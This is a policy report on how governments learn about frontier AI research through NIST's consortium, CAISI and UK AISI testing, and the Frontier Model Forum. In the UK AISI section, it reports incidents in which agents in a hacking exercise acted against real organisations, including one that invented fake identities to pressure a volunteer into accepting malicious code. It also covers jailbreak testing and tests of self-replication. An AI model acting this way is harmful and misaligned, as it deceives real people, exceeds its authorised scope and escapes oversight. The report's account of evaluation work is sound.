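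The public hears last, after the group has agreed on a text and the text has gone through the 30-day review. The published text is a recommendation that biology tests should include procedures that go wrong. It does not identify the company or the model, which might already be on sale by then.

If the company had instead found a problem that embarrassed no one and revealed nothing sensitive, such as an error in a public test's answer key, it could have given the whole finding to NIST, its competitors and the public. The rules work well for shared technical problems, but companies withhold most of what would reveal their own plans.

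### The first year

NIST took no new letters of interest between 15 January 2024 and May 2026, so for more than two years only the 600 or so organisations that had already sent one could join the consortium. A company founded in February 2024 could have become a frontier AI developer in that time without being able to apply.

NIST has given the following membership figures. The last row is a count of the entries on its current list, including a few duplicates.

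| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 200 |
| December 2024 | More than 290 |
| March 2025 | More than 280 |
| June 2025 | Over 290 |
| March 2026 | More than 280 on the website, "290+" in slides |
| July 2026 | Over 280, with 200 new applicants |
| October 2026 | About 190 |

The differences between 280 and 290 may come from nothing more than careless updating. The fall to 190 is too large for that.

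Members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists the five areas they had been working on: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

Members presented three pieces of work:

- **A reporting template.** Organisations could use it to share how they manage risk. It follows NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide to the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content.
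- **Research on chemical and biological misuse.** It dealt with how to assess what a model can do, how to work out who might misuse it and in what way, and how to design the tests.
- **An assessment of safeguards.** It covered the difficulty of preventing deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service.

All three concern methods, and NIST's summary does not mention any company's models or plans. It gives the subjects but not the findings, so an outsider learns that members reached conclusions about testing for biological misuse but not what those conclusions were.

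The template offers the most to a government that wants to follow research. As in Grossman's example of the boxes of apples, officials can learn from what a company leaves out, and a blank field on a standard form is easy to notice. But the template was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline to fill it in at all.

At the meeting, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, praised members for "selflessly working with one another and with the government". Many of them no doubt wanted to make AI safer. Self-interest could also explain why they took part, since members got an early say in guidelines that might one day apply to them.

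### A long silence

At the end of 2024, NIST expected to invite new applications during 2025, but a June 2025 update to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) confirmed that it was still turning them away. Meanwhile, NIST stopped using the word "safety" to describe the group. Its fact sheet from that June, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), refers to "an AI R&D consortium". By March 2026 the group's web page had the heading "NIST AI Consortium", two months before NIST announced the change.

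The announcement was the first news of the consortium in some time, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, added that it had been unclear what the group was doing, because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That description is a little too strong, because NIST had published a list of goals and a summary of the 2024 meeting. But it is hard to find anything else, and those two documents do not show who did what or whether it worked. NIST had promised more, saying on its web pages for years that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

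The consortium may have been working out of public view, or it may have largely stopped. NIST's statements support both readings. NIST (2026) described the research as "ongoing" in its formal notice of the relaunch. But it also announced that it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, and in July it said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. Most likely, some members kept working while others had little to do.

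Some of their work may also have reached the public without the consortium's name on it. NIST often gathers advice from many organisations before it publishes a guide, and readers cannot easily tell which ideas came from consortium members. The group may therefore be more productive than it looks, but such guides would not help an official in another department find out what companies had said.

### The relaunch of May 2026

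America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, called on NIST to use the consortium to develop a new science of measuring AI. NIST followed this recommendation when it relaunched the consortium with a different purpose.

In its original call for members, NIST wanted them to "support and demonstrate pathways to enable safe and trustworthy AI". In the October 2026 version, NIST replaced "safe and trustworthy AI" with "super intelligence systems development".

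NIST seems to be using "super intelligence" as its new term for AI in general, although "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The agency's long-standing web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026. The consortium's list of useful expertise has changed in the same way and now includes "Super Intelligence Explainability and Interpretability". The new term is therefore not evidence that the consortium has begun studying more advanced systems.

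A change in NIST's research priorities may have more effect. In March 2025 it wanted research to better understand how AI affects society and the US economy. A year later it wanted research to "promote the development and use of AI". Good measurement serves both aims, because a hospital, for example, will not buy a system whose reliability it cannot judge. But an agency that has to promote a technology has less reason to look for problems that might slow it down.

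NIST set up six task groups for the work.

| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranking of the gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI |
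| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations | Ways to reduce misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and weakness to attack in models for intelligence analysts, with the intelligence agencies' research body IARPA |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | An exchange of new methods for testing AI in these fields |

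Several of these groups support existing NIST projects. In *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, Schlenoff (2026), who heads AI research at NIST's own laboratory, lists drafts on testing and on documentation among the laboratory's products. If the task groups succeed, their work could again appear under another project's name. Red-teaming and synthetic content, two of the original five areas, no longer have their own groups.

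Under the formal notice, NIST may also set up separate groups for national-security work and decide alone who joins them, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). These groups would have extra security requirements, which NIST planned to settle after the launch. They could matter more for following research, because a company might tell a few vetted people things it would not tell a consortium of 200 organisations.

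NIST screens applicants to the main consortium, including foreign organisations, and selects members from those who sent complete letters of interest, on a first-come, first-served basis. This is a fair way to fill a large group, but an agency trying to learn about frontier AI would choose members for their expertise. The method does less harm here than it might because most of the leading American developers were already members.

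### What members may say

The amended contract gives members one statement they may make in public. A member may say that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new science of measurement for AI, but it must add that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and does not endorse any product or service. NIST tells members to say nothing further and warns that it will "take appropriate action" if they do. Members may share news about NIST's AI work on social media only if NIST published it first, and they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them.

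NIST has a good reason for some of this. The required disclaimer prevents a company from using its membership in advertisements to suggest that the government has approved its products. Members may also speak more frankly if they know that nobody will quote them.

Besides preventing false endorsements, the rule bars members from saying publicly that they think their task group is wasting their time or ignoring a serious danger, or even that it has stopped meeting. The public therefore depends on NIST for news of the consortium, and NIST has published very little.

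### What has happened since August 2026

NIST expected the work to resume in August but does not appear to have announced any meeting or result since then. The visible changes are administrative updates that NIST made on 20 October to its membership list and its invitation to new members.

NIST used to promise that the consortium's work would "be open and transparent and provide a hub" for those interested. In its October invitation, NIST kept the reference to a hub but removed "open and transparent." It now plans to give the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members, so an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell whether the six groups are active.

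NIST now lists about 190 member organisations, down from more than 280. Of the 22 members whose names began with A on the list that NIST (2024) published at the launch, only seven are still there. Those missing include the consulting firm Accenture, the chip designer AMD, the Allen Institute for AI and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions.

NIST does not explain the drop. The most likely cause is the amendment, since existing members had to sign it to stay. Some may have objected to the new purpose or the limits on public statements. Others may have closed or lost interest, or may have overlooked the form and could still return. The 200 organisations that had applied by July have not made up for the losses, either because NIST is still screening them or because it turned many of them down.

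The companies that matter most for following frontier research have stayed in the consortium. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) are all on the October list. So are METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which test advanced models or study how to control them. The list also includes the New York Public Library, the National Retail Federation and the tractor maker Deere. Such members can tell NIST a lot about how people use AI, but they know as little as the government does about what the frontier companies will build next.

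### What the consortium reveals about research direction

The consortium provides little information about the five signals, and none about some of them. No task group collects information about computing and spending. PolicyRisk reports that the 2026 notice includes high-security data centres among its subjects. Talks about how to protect them might reveal something about what companies expect to build, but would not show how a company divides its chips between research and customers. Training methods are trade secrets, and the contract gives companies strong reasons to keep them out of the discussion.

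NIST can learn a little about companies' research agendas and staffing from who takes part. Because the contract names every participant, the agency can see which specialists a company sends and which groups they join. If two companies suddenly added several people to the biology group, an official would want to know why. But people who work on testing and standards often don't decide what to build, so participation is better evidence of a company's worries than of its plans.

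NIST's best clues are likely to be about the abilities of unreleased models, and they will be indirect. The group on evaluation methods has to identify gaps in existing tests, and companies often find these gaps by running the tests on their newest models. If three frontier developers told the group that a test of month-long programming projects had become too easy, NIST could infer that models able to do such projects were on their way, without anyone having disclosed a secret. A cautious company could avoid giving this away by waiting to report the problem until a public model had passed the test.

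The six groups' published plans include no measure of how much AI research is done by AI itself. This is a missed opportunity, because a consortium could supply the consistent measurement that Google's two accounts lacked. Several companies and NIST could agree on a set of research tasks and a way of timing them with and without AI help. Each company could then run the measurement privately and decide what to report, so the figures would be incomplete but comparable.

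The consortium can therefore help a government follow research mainly by making other sources of information more useful. A common test lets an official check a claim that would otherwise be hard to verify. It also makes it harder for a company to excuse a lack of evidence by saying that nobody knows how to run the right test. A documentation template makes it easier to see what a company has left out. Members can do this work without revealing secrets to their competitors, which is probably why a group of this size can do it. The tests and templates are only useful if NIST publishes them and companies use them.

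NIST directs companies to the testing centre, not the consortium, on matters concerning their upcoming releases. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

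## Agreements that let governments test models

CAISI tests models under contracts with individual companies, because the consortium's own contract leaves national-security tests of specific models to separate agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of Grok. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

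### From access to feedback

A test starts when a company gives CAISI access to a model, usually before its public release. Companies often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or adding a filter that blocks certain answers. If the model refuses a request, testers don't learn what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. They use the version with fewer safeguards to see the model's full ability, and compare it with the ordinary version to see how much protection the safeguards add.

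NIST told its advisory committee in March 2026 that the company also waives its terms of service. Those terms normally forbid jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. The waiver lets government testers try to jailbreak the model without breaking the terms.

CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, it works with specialists from other agencies through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it leads. The other members are the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons specialist can compare a model's answers with secret information that the company's staff may not see.

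After testing a model, CAISI gives the developer its results confidentially, and TRAINS passes findings to the parts of government that need them. The developer decides what to fix. CAISI can test the model again after release, when the developer may have changed its safeguards.

In the earlier example, a company's unreleased model had become good at noticing and correcting mistakes in laboratory work, but the consortium heard only a vague warning about a biology test. Under a testing agreement, CAISI's staff could describe a failing experiment to the model and see whether it finds the fault. They would not need to know the training method or wait for the company's lawyers to approve a description. But if they used only the standard test of factual knowledge, they would miss the ability and tell the rest of the government that the model was unremarkable.

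### What the published terms leave out

NIST's announcement and slides only outline the agreements. They don't specify how long before a release CAISI gets a model, whether a company must offer every major model or may choose, whether it has to wait for the results before it launches, or what either side may publish. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

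These details determine how much a test can reveal. In three days, testers can run automated question sets but cannot study whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work. Results also depend on which version is tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. A government could therefore underestimate a model's capabilities even when the company provides access honestly.

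### If a company declines

CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and Transformer points out that frontier companies have no legal duty to listen to the centre. A company can turn down a test, or accept one and ignore the findings.

Refusing to let the government test a model is riskier when a developer needs the goodwill of the rest of the federal government to launch it. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use the two developers' new models.

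That reason is weaker if the tests don't influence the decisions. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on what happened. A company whose model does well in a CAISI test may face the same restrictions as a company that refused testing.

### How UK AISI compares

UK AISI, part of the British government's science department, also relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, but it has more money and staff than CAISI. The two share some partners. UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

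| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Access | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Before and after release, often with safeguards off |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publications | No longer publishes its assessments | Reports on trends and on named models |

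News reports give different ratios for the budgets of CAISI and UK AISI, but both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The Associated Press, in the ABC News report, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan towards CAISI's budget, and found that UK AISI had almost six times as much.

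Developers often publish a model card or system card with a new model, summarising how it works and how it performed in tests. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some, because its results are confidential and a developer might leave out a weakness found in classified testing. But outsiders can't identify a flaw in those models that a company fixed because of CAISI.

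### How separate tests become a trend

To see where research is heading, a government needs results from many models on the same tasks. UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

UK AISI uses its tests to track how quickly models' hacking ability is improving. It first estimates how long each task in a set would take a human expert, using timed attempts for more than a third of the tasks and experts' guesses for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with the same limit on how much text it may process. From the results, UK AISI estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. UK AISI then plots the best models' time horizons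 over time and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

The estimated doubling time for the longest task models can manage, measured by how long the task takes an expert, fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If the longest manageable task takes an expert 16 minutes today, it would take about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's separate tests of software engineering give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

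Officials who had planned around the February trend would still have underestimated the next two models that AISI reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than either rate predicted. Both models also came close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so the institute could tell that its time horizon was long but could not estimate its length.

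UK AISI therefore built harder tests. One of them, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security than its predecessors and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run at a little over five hours and about $50 in computing. However, the cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with a good security team would be harder to attack, though $50 is so little that an attacker could afford many tries.

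UK AISI also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 it found that the best of them matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. With results for both open and closed models, officials can roughly estimate when a dangerous ability will spread. After a closed model with that ability is released, they have perhaps half a year before others can run something similar without any company's safeguards, and longer if they tested the model before its release.

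The results also reach people who can act on them. After advising on the harder tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in December for organisations of all kinds.

The trends report covers other fields as well:

- **Software.** In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%.
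- **Laboratory work.** Beginners who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with beginners who had only the internet. Models were also up to 90% better than human experts at working out why an experiment had failed, so UK AISI already had a test for the ability in the biology example.
- **Escaping control.** Success on simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI had seen no model try to do so unprompted.

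In the trends report, AISI combined results from different developers instead of ranking them. Its later posts name models, so they are more useful for judging which company is ahead.

### What the July 2026 test revealed

Outside testers can also find behaviour that a company's own tests did not reveal. In July 2026 UK AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise in simulated networks. It ran the exercise 122 times, with open internet access and misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

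In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented people and used these fake identities to press a volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm. UK AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people this way.

Anthropic had already reported three similar incidents on 30 July, in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An outside partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet after telling them that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later searched its own transcripts for similar cases, and used Claude to review 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no cases of equal or greater severity beyond the four it knew about by then.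 The search did not include UK AISI's transcripts, which came from a different test under different conditions. Even a company that is thorough and honest about its own tests may not know what someone else's tests would reveal.

UK AISI also gave rival companies' models the same exercise, which no company could easily do with its competitors' unreleased systems. The totals of 17 and two overstate the difference between the companies, because most of the actions by Mythos 5 came from one long effort by a single agent. UK AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, which made them look impossible to complete within the rules. In other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to finish properly.

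The incident also showed that governments that ask for models without safeguards need to protect the public from their own tests. To find out what an attacker could do with a model, UK AISI had given powerful agents access to the real internet, and it noticed the problem only when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It has since promised to control internet access more tightly and to monitor tests while they are running.

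### The request that America go first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Politico's account. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners.

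Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. It said at the time that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. UK AISI had no legal power to require access, and its director acknowledged that it had none.

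The American argument has some force, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in software the US government uses, officials will want to fix them before more people have the model. But giving UK AISI access is a small risk compared with the public release that often follows, and delaying its tests also has a downside for Americans. CAISI and UK AISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and the British institute has routinely found weaknesses that other agencies missed, according to Transformer. If the institute starts testing later, the developer has less time to fix what it finds.

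On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed this to Reuters. UK AISI's December results for two OpenAI models tested with their safeguards off are consistent with the reversal, although OpenAI could also have supplied those versions after release. British access therefore depends on the US government's decisions as well as on the companies' goodwill.

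### Which signals testing covers

Testing is the best way for a government to learn what unreleased models can do, because officials can watch a model work instead of relying on the company's description. However, officials can test only the models that companies offer them. The public cannot tell whether CAISI had tested any of the three internal models on Anthropic's December chart.

Testing gives weaker evidence about how much AI research AI systems do. UK AISI gives models simplified research tasks, and CAISI measures their software engineering ability. A model that fails such tasks is probably not doing much of its developer's research, but one that passes may be doing a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how far the staff trust it and how much computing power they let it use. A test of Gemini 4 could not have shown which of Google's two accounts was more accurate, because both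 were about how Google works.

Unpublished training methods affect how a model behaves, but testers can rarely infer the method from the behaviour. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach, the improvement could have come from more pretraining, a new kind of reinforcement learning or better practice tasks. The cause matters for predicting the next model, because a company can repeat some improvements by spending more on computing, while others happen only once. OpenAI's researchers probably know which kind this was.

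A model's answers reveal even less about the company's computing plans, research agenda and staffing. Two companies' models could get the same test results even if one company had ordered ten times as many chips as the other for the following year, or had just moved half its researchers to a new approach.

A test also comes late in the research. By the time a model is ready for government testers, the company has chosen its methods, paid for the training and probably started on a successor. CAISI could learn more by asking a few factual questions with each test, such as when training finished, whether the company already has a stronger model, and whether it used the same method for both. CAISI could check some of the answers when the next model arrived. NIST lists information-sharing among the purposes of the May agreements, but has not published what information the companies must share.

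## Consortia run by the companies themselves

AI companies also share safety information with one another, mainly through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. No government runs or belongs to the Forum, so officials learn from it only what the companies decide to publish or pass on.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*, and the membership has stayed at six. xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

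To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of working on safety, and intends to contribute. For this purpose, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The makers of the best open-weight models would probably meet the first requirement, since UK AISI found those models to be four to seven months behind the leading ones.

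Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). That is less than a third of CAISI's budget, enough for a small staff but not for a large testing laboratory.

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, reports to a board with one representative from each company. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy or global affairs. They are well placed to judge how regulators might use a disclosure, so they may be careful about approving one. The founders also planned an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, but the Forum now describes only the board of member representatives.

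The Forum has the tax status of a trade association and a policy against lobbying. It does answer official requests for comment, and it submitted five responses to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026. Officials can learn from these responses what the companies are willing to say together.

### What the members tell one another

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

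- **Vulnerabilities.** These are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works or a way to corrupt training data.
- **Threats.** These are attempts to break into or tamper with models, including who might be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

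The third kind could include two of the five signals: the abilities of unreleased models and, less directly, how much research AI can do by itself.

The company whose unreleased model had learned to correct mistakes in laboratory work could say more in the Frontier Model Forum than in NIST's consortium, where its lawyers cut the warning down to almost nothing. The Forum's agreement limits what the other five companies may do with the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security. Google could use the warning to write a better biology test, but not to give Gemini the same skill. However, Google's researchers would know that the skill was achievable, and no contract could undo that, so the company that gave the warning would probably keep its training method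 to itself.

The nine permitted uses do not include telling a government. Judging by that list, Google could not pass the warning to CAISI, although the company that made the discovery could. Outsiders cannot check whether the agreement makes exceptions, because its full text is not public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders also cannot tell how the members would enforce the agreement, or whether they would.

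By February 2026 the companies had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum has also used the arrangement to develop test data and guidance for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have legitimate or harmful purposes. It reports that members have improved their safety as a result, but gives no count of exchanges and no example of a company changing a particular model.

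According to the update, members shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but none of its examples is a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. This fits the companies' incentives. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a company can warn its rivals about one without revealing much about its plans, whereas warning them about a new ability would reveal what it will soon be able to sell.

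### When governments hear

The founders set up the Forum to share information with governments as well as among companies. Nearly three years later, in May 2026, it was still exploring how to do so. In its February update, it planned to add other frontier companies to the exchange first, and to create channels that would include governments only "as needed". Officials may have had private briefings, but the Forum has not announced any regular channel to them.

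The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. It argues that if contributing to a sharing group could trigger a duty to report, a company's lawyers would limit what it contributed. This is plausible, since companies also have less reason to run a test when a regulator can demand the result. But the same argument would justify keeping officials out indefinitely. The Forum could instead give officials a periodic summary without company names, though with only six members, officials could often guess which companies it described.

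In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to Congress on 4 June 2026, Meserole (2026) argued that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 continued a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. His evidence included an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%.

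These figures support his claim less well than they seem to. The rise from 80% to 93% is larger than it looks, because it means the model failed about a third as many tasks. The test also measures software repair, not hacking, and both models had exceeded the trend in UK AISI's hacking tests. Meserole also cited AI systems that had found unknown flaws in real software since 2024, which shows that the ability was not new but is little evidence of how fast it was growing.

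He was right that policymakers could have anticipated much of this, because all his evidence was public. Congress heard the Forum's interpretation of published results, but nothing that could be identified as coming from the private exchange among its members.

Governments get more from the tests and methods that the Forum supports. The Forum's founding members and several philanthropists finance the AI Safety Fund, which helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, about fixing problems in virus experiments. Regulators can use the test, and it could detect the ability described in the laboratory example.

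The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* offers a common way to rate jailbreaks. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and does not yet know whether different assessors will give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, officials will better understand what a company means when it reports a "serious" jailbreak.

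### Why rivals need legal cover

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If six companies learn at a safety meeting that none of them will have a new model ready before spring, each might delay its own launch or keep its prices up, even if nobody proposed it. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects, and judge others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. A customer or rival who wins a private lawsuit can collect three times its losses, so a company may avoid a useful conversation even if it would probably win in court.

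Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under the Act, courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a genuine research venture rather than condemn it automatically. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later sues them successfully can normally recover only actual damages. The government publishes a notice naming the members and their general aims. Officials learn a little about the research from the notification, but not its results.

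The 1984 Act does not protect competitors that exchange prices, costs or marketing plans when the research does not require it. It also does not cover most agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would probably not protect companies that agreed to restrict their research under the common limits on progress that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection for a narrower kind of information. Companies that follow its rules may exchange security flaws, defensive measures and signs of cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The Act also protects them from many lawsuits over sharing this information, exempts what they give the government from public records requests, and limits how regulators can use it. A company could plausibly use the Act to share a method for getting around a model's safeguards against hacking.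 The Act would not cover a new training method or a discovery that a model is good at virology, so its protection is strongest for information that reveals little about the direction of research.

Companies also cannot count on the Act lasting. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a short period. By 13 November 2026 it was close to expiring again, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Without the Act, companies can still share information, but at greater legal risk.

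In his testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law. The two US antitrust agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency.

Antitrust law can explain why the Forum's lawyers monitor what rivals tell each other, but it does not stop Anthropic from telling CAISI about its own model. Fear of publicity, leaks and new rules better explains why companies withhold information from governments, and an antitrust exemption would not reduce that fear.

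### The centre that Washington proposed

The US government announced plans for its own information-sharing centre in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The centre would share warnings about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks.

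The centre does not seem to have opened. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would be an obvious choice to run it, but has had no part in the White House's new AI task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts were concerned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. On 12 November the task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' summary of a Reuters report.

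Others have suggested building on existing arrangements. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report proposing that AI become its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. AI companies would then get federal security services like those other sectors already receive. Meserole advised Congress to improve existing channels because new institutions take longer to earn trust. That advice is sensible for sharing warnings about attacks, but the existing channels for following the direction of research are mostly each company's private dealings with CAISI. A new centre would add little to what the government learns about research direction, because it would mainly receive reports of past attacks.

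### A standards authority without a government

Three of the Forum's members want a body with more power than the Forum. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call the proposed body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on a report in The Information.

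Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

Under the current plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it should also test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They expect to leave Meta and many makers of open models out of the first round of assessments, so some in the industry worry that competitors will have little say in the standards.

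Their model is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. But the federal Securities and Exchange Commission inspects FINRA and approves most of its rules. An AI authority without such oversight might collect incident reports and test results from every leading developer and have no duty to show them to any official. It could then be the best-informed body in the field, and the government could depend on it for information as it now depends on the companies.

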